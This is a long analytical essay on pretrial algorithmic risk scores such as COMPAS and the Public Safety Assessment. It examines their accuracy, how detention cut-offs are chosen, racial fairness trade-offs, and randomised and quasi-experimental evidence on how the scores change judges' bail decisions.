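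The type of offence is a bigger mismatch. Of the 1,059 people in the study with a new arrest within six months, 232 had one for violence, even under a broad definition that included threats. The rest may have done things a court would reasonably want to prevent, but many of those arrests would have little to do with the danger to the community that courts consider under Florida law.

The violence score is more relevant to the judge's decision, but few people with high scores were arrested for violence within six months. Between 6% and 7% of those who scored 8, 9 or 10 had a new violent arrest in that time, three or four times the rate of 1.5% to 2% among those who scored from 1 to 4.

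### The failure-to-appear score

Half of the judge's task is to assess whether a defendant will return to court, and only the failure-to-appear score addresses this directly. Larson and colleagues left that score out of their analysis, and the many papers on the ProPublica file barely cover it. The main evidence about the score comes from the 2010 study, and it isn't encouraging.

People with a medium score missed court more often than people with a low one. But after the first two months or so, people with a high score missed court about as often as people with a medium one. At six months the rates for these two groups were 15.7% and 15.6%. With 961 and 391 people in the groups, the true rates could differ by about four points in either direction, but the data show no sign of the steep rise one would expect from medium to high.

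The rates for individual scores are even less orderly. Within twelve months, 8.1% of the people who scored 1 and 10.5% of those who scored 2 had missed a hearing. From 3 upwards, the rate moved up and down between 14% and 21%. It was 18.3% for a 3, which is labelled low risk, and 19.3% for an 8, which is labelled high. People who scored 10 had the lowest rate in that range, but fewer than ten of them missed a hearing, so that rate is unreliable. The score could apparently identify a group of very reliable defendants but did little to distinguish among the rest.

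The score predicted missed court dates least well for white defendants. At six months, 16.8% of white defendants with a medium score had missed court, compared with 11.2% of those with a high score. For Black defendants, the rate rose with the score, from 9.3% for low to 15.0% for medium and 18.0% for high.

Even these figures are uncertain. The sheriff's data didn't link missed hearings to cases, so a defendant could be counted as failing to appear when the missed hearing was for a charge that predated the arrest in the study. The report's summary table also shows 62% of defendants missing court within twelve months, while its breakdown by score implies about 13%, and the text doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure is more believable, since none of the 33 Florida programmes that OPPAGA surveyed for 2024 had a failure-to-appear rate above 11.9%, though those programmes cover only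 people under supervision.

Blomberg and colleagues recommended further study of the failure-to-appear scale and possible changes to its questions. They still concluded that COMPAS predicted all three outcomes with "high levels of accuracy", though their tables don't support that for missed hearings.

Even with a better score, a judge would still have to choose how to respond to it, because a defendant may miss a hearing by fleeing the state or by forgetting the date. Florida now has a free reminder service, e-Notify, and anyone who registers gets a text or email 14 days, 7 days and 1 day before a hearing. For a forgetful defendant with a high score, reminders are a more fitting response than jail.

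### Advice or answer

Northpointe has maintained that COMPAS informs a person's decision rather than making it, so the company expects staff to overrule the computed risk now and then. Tim Brennan, Northpointe's co-founder, testified in a Wisconsin appeal that he didn't like the idea of COMPAS being "the sole evidence that a decision would be based upon".

The case in which he said this shows why critics find the distinction too neat. Paul Zilly had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. Judge James Babler saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence and a medium risk for recidivism, called the assessment "about as bad as it could be", and gave him two years in prison. After Brennan's testimony, Babler cut the sentence to eighteen months and said he would probably have imposed that without COMPAS. The score wasn't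 the sole evidence and no rule bound Babler to follow it, but by his own account it had probably added six months to the original sentence.

Babler's remark came from a sentencing, and neither it nor Hurley's claim to have stopped relying on the scores measures how much they influenced judges. ProPublica found only a slight correlation between scores and time in jail before trial in Broward, which could have other causes, such as high scorers being too poor to pay a bond. But the criticism doesn't depend on judges always following the scores. "High risk" sounds like a finding about the defendant and, at a bail hearing, like a reason to deny release. Under the pretrial division's protocol, an 8 was a reason for electronic monitoring, and a judge who saw that score as a bar on a chart could easily read it as a reason for detention.

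Mark Boessenecker, a judge in Napa County, California, trains other judges to use risk scores. He warns them that a man who has abused a child every day for a year could come out as low risk because he has a job, while a drunk man looks high risk because he is homeless. He finds the scores useful for choosing probation conditions but not for deciding who should go to prison.

A county could replace the label "high" with the rate behind it, such as "About 7 in 100 people with this score had a new violent arrest within six months." This would give judges more information and let them decide whether 7 in 100 is too many. But it would take longer to read, and the county would need a local study that somebody keeps up to date. Scharf's praise for simple charts suggests that Broward was paying partly for speed.

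### Whether Broward still uses COMPAS

The available sources don't establish whether Broward still used COMPAS before trial in 2025 or 2026, or whether another tool has replaced it. ProPublica described the practice in the present tense in May 2016, and Scharf said then that the county would review the findings, but the outcome of that review is unclear.

The pretrial programme itself still operates. In 2024 it supervised 9,400 defendants on a budget of $11.3 million, both the highest in Florida. The sheriff's division renewed its accreditation on 24 June 2026, according to FAO's *Pretrial & Probation*, a list of accredited agencies that has no information on risk tools.

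OPPAGA's review comes closest to showing whether Broward still uses COMPAS. In 2024, 22 of the 33 programmes it surveyed used a risk assessment, and they used ten tools in total. The review names nine, and COMPAS isn't one of them. The most common was the Florida Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, which eight programmes used. Broward may have switched to one of the nine, it may be using the unnamed tenth, which could be COMPAS, or it may have stopped using risk scores. Because COMPAS isn't among the nine, it is fairly unlikely to still be common in Florida's pretrial programmes, but one large county could still be using it.

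Evidence from other states is no firmer. *About Risk Assessment*, a web page of the National Center for State Courts, lists New York as the place where Northpointe's tool is "currently used", but the page is undated and the documents it cites for the tool and its implementation are from 2014 and 2015. The jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, was using COMPAS between 2021 and 2024 to assign security levels to people it held, which is a different decision from whether to release them.

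The name "COMPAS" is also ambiguous. A reading list from the Supreme Court of Ohio separately lists the COMPAS practitioners' guide and the second version of the COMPAS Pretrial Release Risk Scale, an eight-item instrument that Northpointe developed in Michigan. A court that reports using "COMPAS" at bail hearings today could mean that scale, in which case it could learn very little about its own scores from the Broward results.

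## Where to draw the line between release and detention

Before a COMPAS score can affect a defendant's release, someone must decide how high a score justifies detention. Northpointe's guide leaves that decision to its users. Broward's protocol matched each score with a form of supervision but set no score at which a judge should refuse release. Wherever a court sets the cutoff, it will jail some people who would not have committed crimes and release others who will. If the predictions stay the same, moving the cutoff to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

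### What each error costs

The general principle, as Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, puts it, is to make the decision with the lowest expected cost. Elkan recommends estimating the probabilities first and bringing in the costs only afterwards. For a bail judge there are two costs:

- D, the cost of detaining someone who would not have committed a new crime
- C, the cost of releasing someone who does commit one

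If a defendant's estimated risk of a new crime is p, then:

expected cost of detention = (1 − p) × D

expected cost of release = p × C

Detention is the cheaper choice when p × C is larger than (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to:

detain if p > D ÷ (C + D)

Suppose a county considers a new violent offence four times as bad as a needless month in jail. Its cut-off for detention is then a risk of 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%. Jailing 100 people who each have a 15% risk for a month would mean 85 needless months in jail. Releasing them would lead to 15 offences, which are as bad as 60 needless months (15 × 4), so the county should release them. For 100 people who each have a 30% risk, detention would mean 70 needless months and release would be as bad as 120, so it should detain them. The cut-off depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so it is 50% if both are equally bad.

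This formula leaves out the harm that jail does to people who would have offended. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) counts the harm to everyone detained, so under its formula a court should detain when p is larger than D ÷ C. That raises the county's cut-off from 20% to 25%. The two formulas agree if C in the first means the harm of the crime minus the harm of the detention that would have prevented it.

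The law professors Stevenson and Mayson argue in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* that American law requires the second version. A court may not punish anyone before trial, so it can't give a defendant's suffering less weight just because he is probably guilty or dangerous. To compare the harm of detention with the harm of crime, they asked people how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of various crimes. The median answers were one day for a burglary, three days for a robbery and a month for an aggravated assault.

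If a month in jail is as bad as an assault, D equals C. The first formula then gives a cut-off of 50% for a month's detention, and the second gives 100%, so a judge would have to be certain that the defendant would otherwise commit an assault. The risk in COMPAS's highest risk group is far below both cut-offs. In the 2010 Broward validation study, cited by Stevenson and Mayson, 2.5% of that group had a new arrest for violence within a month. A court would have to jail forty such people for a month to prevent one such arrest. Even under the first formula, this would make sense only if a violent offence were at least 39 times as bad as a needless month in jail.

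The comparison is a little too favourable to release, because not every violent offence leads to an arrest. If half of them did, the figure of forty people would fall to twenty. The survey answers are also hypothetical, although people who had been in jail or been victims of crime gave similar answers. Stevenson and Mayson leave out wider effects, such as fear in the community and the expense of running a jail, and expect some of these to favour detention and others to favour release.

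A judge can also choose something between jail and unconditional release, which raises the risk level above which jail is the best choice. Suppose that in the county with the 20% cut-off, an ankle monitor does a tenth of the harm of jail and prevents half of the offences. Unconditional release then does the least total harm for people with a risk below about 5%, the monitor does the least between 5% and 31%, and jail does the least only above 31%.

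### A tilt against all defendants

The dispute over COMPAS has mostly been about which defendants it treats worse. Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024), in *Code is law*, argue that it is biased against all of them. They used 5,759 Broward defendants from the version of the data that Rudin and her co-authors had reprocessed, and set 1,440 aside for testing. They then asked what would happen if a judge jailed everyone at or above a given score. The last row of this table follows from their counts:

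| | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly cleared | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 4 | 577 (40.1%) | 73 (5.1%) | 650 |
| Cut-off of 7 | 239 (16.6%) | 275 (19.1%) | 514 |
| Release everyone | 0 | 514 (35.7%) | 514 |

A cut-off of 7 is therefore exactly as accurate as releasing everyone. Accuracy was highest with a cut-off of 9. Engel and colleagues conclude that any judge who relies on the scores and sets the cut-off below 9 favours potential victims over defendants, probably without knowing it. They argue that a company has in effect made that choice, which no legislature has ever debated.

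Their benchmark is accuracy, which counts a needless detention and a missed recidivist as equally bad. Under the cost rule, that means a cut-off at a 50% risk. Engel and colleagues converted the raw scores into risks, and a score of 9 starts at almost exactly 50%, so its high accuracy is to be expected. A 7 starts at about 38% and a 4 at about 23%. A cut-off of 7 would suit a court that considers a new crime 1.6 times as bad as a needless detention, and a cut-off of 4 would suit one that considers it 3.3 times as bad. Those ratios are open to dispute, but they are not errors. The outcome in these data includes both armed robbery, for which 3.3 may seem low, and driving with an expired licence, for which it is far too high.

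Engel and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is a value judgement. They attribute the size of the tilt to most arrested people having a fairly low risk, and they illustrate this with simulated populations. In one, where every risk from 0 to 100% is equally common, a cut-off of 20% would jail 48% of people rightly and 32% needlessly. In another, where low risks are more common, the same cut-off would jail 24% rightly and 41% needlessly.

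The simulation is also evidence against calling the imbalance a bias. A county that considers a crime four times as bad as a needless detention should draw the line at a 20% risk in both populations, even though the balance of errors differs between them. To judge whether a line is in the right place, one has to look at the risk of the people just above and below it.

Engel and colleagues' cut-offs make COMPAS look harsher than it was in Broward. They treat a 4 as medium risk and a 7 as high, although they acknowledge that COMPAS labels a 4 as low and starts the high category at 8. They also recalculated the deciles so that each holds an equal share of Broward's defendants. The county's actual scores skew low, so many people with a recalculated 4 would have had a lower score in court. At the actual cut-off between low and medium, 1,282 people (21%) in the corrected two-year file were wrongly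 flagged and 841 (14%) were wrongly cleared. That is 1.5 needless flags for each missed recidivist, compared with 7.9 at the recalculated 4. If a judge detained only people labelled "high", missed recidivists would outnumber needless detentions.

The two-year outcome distorts the result in the other direction. A cut-off of 4 correctly flagged 441 people in the test set, but some of them were rearrested only after their trial, so detaining them before trial would also have been needless. In the 2010 validation study, 42% of Broward's high scorers had a new arrest within six months of release. A court that weighed both errors equally and expected trials within six months would therefore have no reason to detain even the high-risk group as a whole.

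Engel and colleagues also suggest that following the scores may violate the federal requirement of "clear and convincing evidence" for detaining someone as dangerous, although Broward's judges apply Florida law. Their argument seems to assume that the evidence must prove the person will commit a crime. The federal statute requires clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably assure safety, and a prosecutor could clearly prove that someone poses a 30% risk.

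To show that the tilt is avoidable, the three researchers trained a neural network for each cut-off to predict when COMPAS would be wrong. With this correction, a court would release 761 of the 926 people who had no new arrest and jail 201 of the 514 who did. That makes 478 errors, 36 fewer than releasing everyone. The article's abstract calls the added risk of releasing someone who reoffends slight. That is fair compared with a cut-off of 7, where the number of missed recidivists rises from 275 to 313, but at a cut-off of 4 it rises from 73 to 313.

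The corrected results are nearly the same whatever cut-off the judge picks, because the correction builds in equal weights. It therefore takes away the judge's choice, which the labels obscure. Engel and colleagues don't recommend adopting the correction, and they point out that a legislature could have the network trained for a different balance.

They mainly recommend that legislators or courts openly decide how many needless detentions to accept for each crime prevented. That recommendation doesn't depend on accuracy being the right benchmark. A law that set the threshold as a decile would work poorly, because the risk a decile represents depends on the norm group. The law would have to specify a level of risk, a kind of offence and a period, such as a 20% risk of a violent offence before trial.

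### One cut-off or one for each race

A legislature that had settled the ratio would still have to decide whether to apply the same line to everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated what a county would give up by drawing different lines for Black and white defendants to equalise the results.

"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" first proves which rules prevent the most crime. With no fairness requirement, the best rule is a single risk cut-off for everyone. If the county also wants equal detention rates or equal false positive rates across races, the best rule is a separate cut-off for each race. The proof for false positive rates starts with a rule that jails some lower-risk people while releasing higher-risk people of the same race. Releasing a lower-risk person reduces the false positive rate by more than jailing a higher-risk person increases it. The county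 can therefore release some lower-risk people, jail a larger number of higher-risk people, and prevent more crime at the same false positive rate. Such swaps remain possible until everyone of that race above a certain risk is in jail and everyone below it is free.

The test used 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward and counted only arrests for violence. Corbett-Davies and colleagues built their own risk model without race, and it ranked people slightly better than the COMPAS violence score (a concordance of 75% against 73%). Every rule had to detain 30% of defendants, the share with a medium or high violence score. They averaged the results over 100 random divisions of the data:

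| What the county equalises | Detainees who would be free under a single cut-off | Added violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single cut-off would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later violent arrest, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Equal detention rates would mean detaining 30% of each group. In a group of 1,000 defendants with the same racial mix, about fifty of the 300 people detained would be lower-risk white defendants held in place of higher-risk Black defendants. These fifty are the 17% in the table. The 9% is a relative increase, so if the 700 people released under a single cut-off would have had 60 violent arrests, equal detention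 rates would raise that number to about 65.

Like those in *Code is law*, these estimates cover two years, so the number of extra crimes before trial would be smaller. The sample size also matches the number of Black and white defendants in ProPublica's violence sample, which contains too many violent recidivists. The percentages might still hold despite both problems, since they compare two rules on the same people.

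The conflict can arise even when the groups have the same base rate, although the impossibility theorem applies only when base rates differ. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example of two groups with the same average risk, one of which has more people at the high end. A single cut-off would detain more of that group.

"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" doesn't say whether a county should use a single risk cut-off or separate ones by race, but it mentions a legal reason to prefer the single cut-off. With separate cut-offs, a court could release a Black defendant and jail an equally risky white one, and American judges would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding constitutional test, to such a rule. A county could reduce the harm of wrong decisions without classifying anyone by race, by collecting better data, raising the cut-off for everyone or replacing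 jail with supervision.

### The reply that the cost is overstated

All these estimates treat an arrest as a crime. *Fairness Deconstructed* (Movva, 2021) objects that such research equates an algorithm's accuracy with its effect on public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai likewise argue that making an algorithm fairer may reduce only its accuracy in predicting arrests. They also cite computer science research showing that a task usually has several equally accurate models, some of which discriminate less than others.

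Their evidence on arrests is strongest for drugs. Black people account for about 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted only arrests for violent crime, and they cite research in which the racial make-up of those arrested for such crime matched victims' reports. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite studies that find no higher rate of violent crime among Black people after controlling for neighbourhood and economic conditions. Those studies test whether race itself matters, but a risk estimate depends on how often people in each group offend, whatever the reason.

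For their own test, they trained models on the COMPAS data with and without fairness constraints. The first constraint required the models to label Black defendants and all other defendants "low risk" at the same rate. With this constraint, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 52.5% for Black defendants and from 81.9% to 78.2% for everyone else. Accuracy here apparently means agreement with COMPAS's own label, because the data they used at this stage contain no later arrests. If so, it doesn't measure how well the models predict arrests or crimes.

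They then compared the predictions with actual new arrests, using the corrected file. "Positive" usually refers to the outcome a test is meant to detect, in this case a new arrest, though *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) points out that the naming is arbitrary. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai follow the usual convention in one part of their article, but in the part on accuracy they use "positive" to mean low risk. Their "false positives" there are people the model rated low risk who then had a new arrest. When they call an increase in false positives desirable, they are therefore defending more releases, not more needless detention.

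In plainer terms, their counts for 1,244 people are:

| | People flagged | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly cleared | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test, no constraint | 300 | 90 | 231 | 321 |
| First test, equal rates of low-risk labels | 23 | 3 | 421 | 424 |
| Second test, no constraint | 431 | 141 | 151 | 292 |
| Second test, constraint on error rates | 219 | 39 | 261 | 300 |

In the first test, the constrained model treats the races equally by flagging almost nobody. Its accuracy is 66%, compared with 74% without the constraint, and predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been right 65% of the time. The constrained model wrongly clears 190 more people and wrongly flags 87 fewer. That is an improvement only if a needless detention is more than twice as bad as a missed arrest.

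The second test gives their claim more support, since total errors rise only from 292 to 300. But the accuracy figure again doesn't show that 110 more people are wrongly cleared and 102 fewer are wrongly flagged. The model also doesn't achieve equal error rates. It clears 51% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest and 72% of the other defendants who did, a gap of 21 points, down from 26.

Neither test isolates the effect of the fairness constraint, because the constrained model also flags far fewer people, and much of the change in errors would follow from that alone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues held the number of detainees fixed, so any added crime in their analysis came from changing which people were detained.

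Because the figures rely only on arrests, they also can't show that the lost accuracy is harmless. Some of the additional missed arrests may have been of people who had done nothing wrong, but the article doesn't estimate how many. If the main problem is that police catch Black offenders more often than white ones, most of the recorded arrests still reflect real offences, and the data understate the risk of white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had warned of this problem. Correcting it would mean raising the estimates for white defendants, but in the first test the number of non-Black people flagged falls from 82 to 9.

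Cofone and Khern-am-nuai could defend the second model better by comparing the harm of missed arrests with the harm of needless detention. Many of the arrests it misses are probably for minor offences, and the median respondent in Stevenson and Mayson's survey considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary. A court that shares that view should accept 110 missed arrests to avoid 102 needless detentions. It could make a similar trade-off by raising a single cut-off for everyone.

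## What risk scores change in judges' decisions

A cut-off affects defendants only if judges act on it. No judge in Broward County had to jail everyone above a certain score, though research on where to set the cut-off has mostly assumed that judges would. Comparing the jail time of high and low scorers can't show whether COMPAS changed who stayed in jail, because high scorers tend to have longer criminal records, which a judge can read without COMPAS. To measure the effect of the scores, researchers need to compare defendants who are alike in everything except what the judge knew about their scores.

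### Either side of a label

The economist Bo Cowgill looked for such defendants in ProPublica's data. His 2018 working paper, *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion*, uses a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just below and just above a threshold. The COMPAS label changes at two thresholds, 5 and 8.

In Northpointe's composite norm group, a raw score of 0.19 gives a 7 and a raw score of 0.21 gives an 8. On the age curve that Rudin and her co-authors reconstructed, being four months older could lower a young defendant's raw score by 0.02. People whose raw scores are this close pose practically the same risk and should have similar records on average. If those with an 8 stay in jail more often than those with a 7, the likely reason is the number or label the judge saw. Both change between 7 and 8, but a researcher can separate their effects by checking the boundary between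 5 and 6, where only the number changes.

Barenstein reports that Cowgill found "a non-trivial effect at score class breakpoints". Barenstein gives no figure for the effect and doesn't mention any difference by race. The finding is some direct evidence that the labels influenced pretrial decisions in Broward, but it doesn't establish how many people stayed in jail because of them.

Barenstein was also unsure whether Cowgill had corrected the error that left 998 extra recidivists in the two-year file, or whether a correction would matter. Whether it matters depends on which file Cowgill used. The full list of pretrial defendants has no two-year filter, so the error wouldn't affect a study of jail time based on that list. The two-year file would be a poor choice even with the 998 removed, because a long stay in jail could exclude people with no new arrest, and a study of detention shouldn't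 select people by how long they were in jail.

Judge Hurley, who handled most of the county's first appearances, recalled that he stopped relying on the scores around 2014. This is a little hard to reconcile with Cowgill's result, but both could be true because the data start in January 2013, other judges could ask for scores at later bond hearings, and a label may influence someone who believes he is ignoring it.

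### Broward's sentences before and after COMPAS

Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, in *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* (2024), compared more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. They studied confinement imposed as part of a criminal sentence, not bail decisions. People whom COMPAS rated low risk were much less likely to be sentenced to confinement than comparable people had been before its adoption, and people it rated high risk were much more likely to be. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them grew.

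A made-up example shows how risk scores can reduce confinement for both Black and white defendants while creating a gap between them. Suppose judges confined 40% of defendants of each race before they had the scores, and now confine 20% of low scorers and 50% of medium and high scorers. In ProPublica's two-year file, 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants had a medium or high score. With those shares, confinement would fall to 38% for Black defendants and 31% for white defendants, a gap of 7 points.

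It is less clear that COMPAS caused the changes. The sheriff's office said that Broward kept the scores out of sentencing, but they could still have affected sentences indirectly. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) cites several studies that found that pretrial detention makes a conviction more likely. A low score that helped someone go home before trial might therefore also have helped them avoid a jail sentence.

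Another problem with the comparison of low and high scorers is that defendants before COMPAS had no scores, so they can be matched to later defendants only on their court records. But the score also draws on answers about work and drugs. Among people with identical court records, low scorers probably have steadier jobs and fewer drug problems, and a judge who heard about this might have been lenient without seeing any score. Some of the divergence between low and high scorers would then appear even if judges ignored COMPAS. The overall fall in confinement doesn't have this weakness, but other changes in Broward's courts could have contributed to it. The county adopted COMPAS because its jails were crowded, and crowding itself gives judges a reason to jail fewer people. Bahl and colleagues describe their findings as potential associations.

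### A sudden start in Texas

Other places introduced risk scores in ways that make the effect easier to measure. On 14 January 2013, Travis County, Texas, began using a research-based risk score for most people booked into its jail. It had used none before, apart from a pilot in the preceding months. The county hadn't advertised the date, and hardly anyone could have timed an arrest around it. Sloan and colleagues therefore compared defendants booked shortly before the change with those booked shortly after.

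The tool was the Ohio Risk Assessment System's pretrial instrument. It adds up points for age at arrest, missed hearings, past jail terms, employment, stability of housing and drug abuse. The estimates were:

- release without money bail rose by 3 to 5 percentage points
- detention for more than two days fell by about 3 points
- arrests for non-violent crimes before trial rose by about 1 point, an estimate that was usually not statistically significant
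- arrests for violent crimes before trial did not rise

To check that these changes weren't ordinary fluctuations, Sloan and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the policy had begun on each of 910 earlier dates. The real change in bonds was larger than 98% of the changes they found for those dates. Since only about 80% of defendants received a score, the effect on those who did was probably somewhat larger, around 4 to 6 points for release without money bail.

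Poor defendants seem to have benefited most. The estimated effects for them were two to three times those for other defendants, though too imprecise to show that the groups differed. This pattern makes sense because a person with money can usually leave jail whichever bond the judge chooses. The study includes no results by race.

The effect on bonds lasted only about two months. Sloan and colleagues suggest that judges and pretrial staff, who were trained around the start date, paid close attention to the scores at first and then lost interest. They note that Megan Stevenson found a similar decline in Kentucky. If this is common, a study of a tool's first few months will overstate the tool's effect over several years.

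### The same score with a recommendation

In Travis County, pretrial officers often turned the score into a recommendation and passed it to the judge if it favoured release. The judges may have responded more to the recommendation than to the score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used a policy change in Kentucky to separate their effects.

Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges could see whether a defendant's predicted risk of missing court or being rearrested was low, moderate or high. That month, the state began recommending that they set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, without changing how risk was calculated. The recommendation gave judges no new information about any defendant, so it should have had no effect on their decisions if a risk tool influences judges only by informing them.

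Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants, for whom there was no new recommendation. Albright also compared defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. Some other things already differed across that line, so Albright measured how much the gap between the two sides grew after June 2011. Decisions without money bail rose by around 40% for moderate-risk defendants near the line.

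These figures may also include the effect of some judges looking at the risk level for the first time, because the new policy required them to consider it. To estimate how often judges had already used the levels, Albright examined bail decisions at the line between low and moderate, where the level changes but the recommendation stays the same. The jump in decisions at that line suggested that judges had been using the levels in about 80% of cases before the policy. After adjusting for this, Albright found that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the upper line.

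A second check was limited to people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no past convictions, missed hearings or other risk factors. Judges could tell without software that these people were low risk, but release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation to release protects judges from some of the blame if the person they release commits a crime. This is an interpretation, and the data on bail decisions can't show what judges were worried about. But it fits the misdemeanour cases well, since it is hard to see what else judges could have learned from the recommendation in those cases.

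Broward's protocol matched scores with kinds of supervision but never recommended detention. The county was therefore more like Kentucky before June 2011 than after it, so the large effect in Kentucky is a poor guide to how COMPAS affected decisions in Broward. Kentucky's recommendation also encouraged only leniency, whereas a "high" COMPAS label, if it had any effect, presumably made judges stricter.

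### The trial in Dane County

A randomised trial provides better evidence than any comparison of dates or thresholds. Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and elsewhere ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures paid scientists to develop. The tool uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score, from 1 to 6, the risk of a missed hearing and the risk of a new crime. It also adds a warning flag for violence. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court.

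In the experiment reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the assessment only for even-numbered cases. Staff calculated the assessment for every case, so the researchers also knew what the tool would have recommended in the cases where the judge did not see it.

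The interim data cover 1,891 people. Judges gave signature bonds to 74.8% of defendants without the tool and 74.4% with it, which looks like no effect at all. But Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, sorted the same decisions by what the tool had recommended:

| Share given cash bail | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
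| Tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

Judges agreed with the tool in 70% of cases when they couldn't see it and in 76% when they could, an increase of 5.6 percentage points. Seeing the tool changed which people had to pay bail, but the shifts in each direction cancelled out in the total.

The next question is whether the new decisions were better. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then misbehaves, and cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind. The random assignment gets round this, because both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. The number of errors in a group can be written as:

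errors = (signature bond, new crime) − (signature bond, no new crime) + (everyone who would commit no new crime on a signature bond)

The last term is unknown but should be equal in the two groups, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Using the counts in Imai and colleagues' article, the known part is:

without the tool: (211 − 494) ÷ 943 = −0.300

with the tool: (202 − 503) ÷ 948 = −0.318

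The error rate for new crimes was therefore just under 2 percentage points lower with the tool. That is about half a standard error and could easily be chance. The error rates for missed hearings and violent crimes were slightly higher with the tool, also by less than a standard error. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the tool didn't improve the judges' accuracy. Following its recommendations automatically would generally have been worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have committed a new crime or missed a hearing.

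Imai and colleagues saw hints that the tool's effect differed by sex. Women received signature bonds in 79% of cases without the tool and 84% with it, while for men the share fell from 74% to 72%. The increase for women is only a little more than one standard error, so the evidence is at most "suggestive", as they call it. They found no substantial effect on racial disparities. Among men, the share receiving signature bonds fell from 71% to 70% for non-white defendants and from 76% to 73% for white defendants. But the samples are too small to rule out that the tool widened or narrowed the racial gap by several points.

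The final results, published in January 2024 by Griffin, Danser and colleagues in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, again showed modest movement towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the tool was available and 58% when it was not. Most of the difference was an increase in cash bail of $500 or less. The share of people with a new crime before their case ended was 28% with the tool and 27% without it. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

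Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may have been poor at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, where the rate of missed hearings rose only modestly with the score. Bail may also have little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on a low cash bail. For the rest, the choice between the two made no difference to the outcome, so better predictions couldn't have helped much.

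### The trial in Utah

A second trial, in four Utah counties, had a different result. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests. Judges there made the initial decision from paper files, without a hearing, and a random draw determined whether each file included the Public Safety Assessment. They required no cash bail from 18.3% of defendants without the assessment and 23.6% with it, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

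The tool increased judges' agreement with its recommendations by almost the same amount in both places. In Utah, agreement rose from about 42% to 48%. The totals changed differently because the judges started from different positions. Dane County's judges were more lenient than the tool, and its recommendations made bail more likely for some people and less likely for others. Utah's judges were much harsher. The tool recommended release without cash bail for about two thirds of defendants, so most of the disagreements it could resolve were cases where the judge would have required cash bail.

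The new leniency had no clear effect on crime. Combining the tables in *Triage Score* gives a two-year rate of new offences of about 16% without the tool and 17% with it, a difference of roughly one standard error. "Release" in these figures means only that the judge asked for no cash bail in that case, so some people counted as released stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold.

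Imai and colleagues think that whether the tool helped depends on how bad each outcome is, so they give no single verdict. They tried many combinations of assumptions about how harmful a new crime, cash bail itself and regret over an unnecessary decision are. The more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the wider the range of other assumptions under which judges did better with the tool. This is to be expected when the tool's main effect is to reduce cash bail.

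Imai and colleagues also criticise risk scores in general, including COMPAS, because they predict what will happen if the court does nothing. Two people can have the same high score even though having to post bail would keep one out of trouble and the other would be arrested again anyway. They propose "triage scores" that would take account of what happens under each decision, but they haven't built one. That would be difficult because nobody can see how the same person behaves both with bail and without it.

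### When judges overrule the tool

Judges in all these places often went against the advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked whether the judges had good reason to. Their data come from a large mid-Atlantic city with a long-established pretrial tool. Release rates there fall sharply at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detention. Cowgill looked for the same kind of jump in Broward, and its presence here shows that judges do respond to the advice.

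A strict judge releases fewer defendants, so fewer released defendants get into trouble. To remove this effect, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 70% who had the lowest scores. Some of those defendants had stayed in jail, so Angelova and colleagues estimated how they would have behaved from other judges' releases, much as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did for New York.

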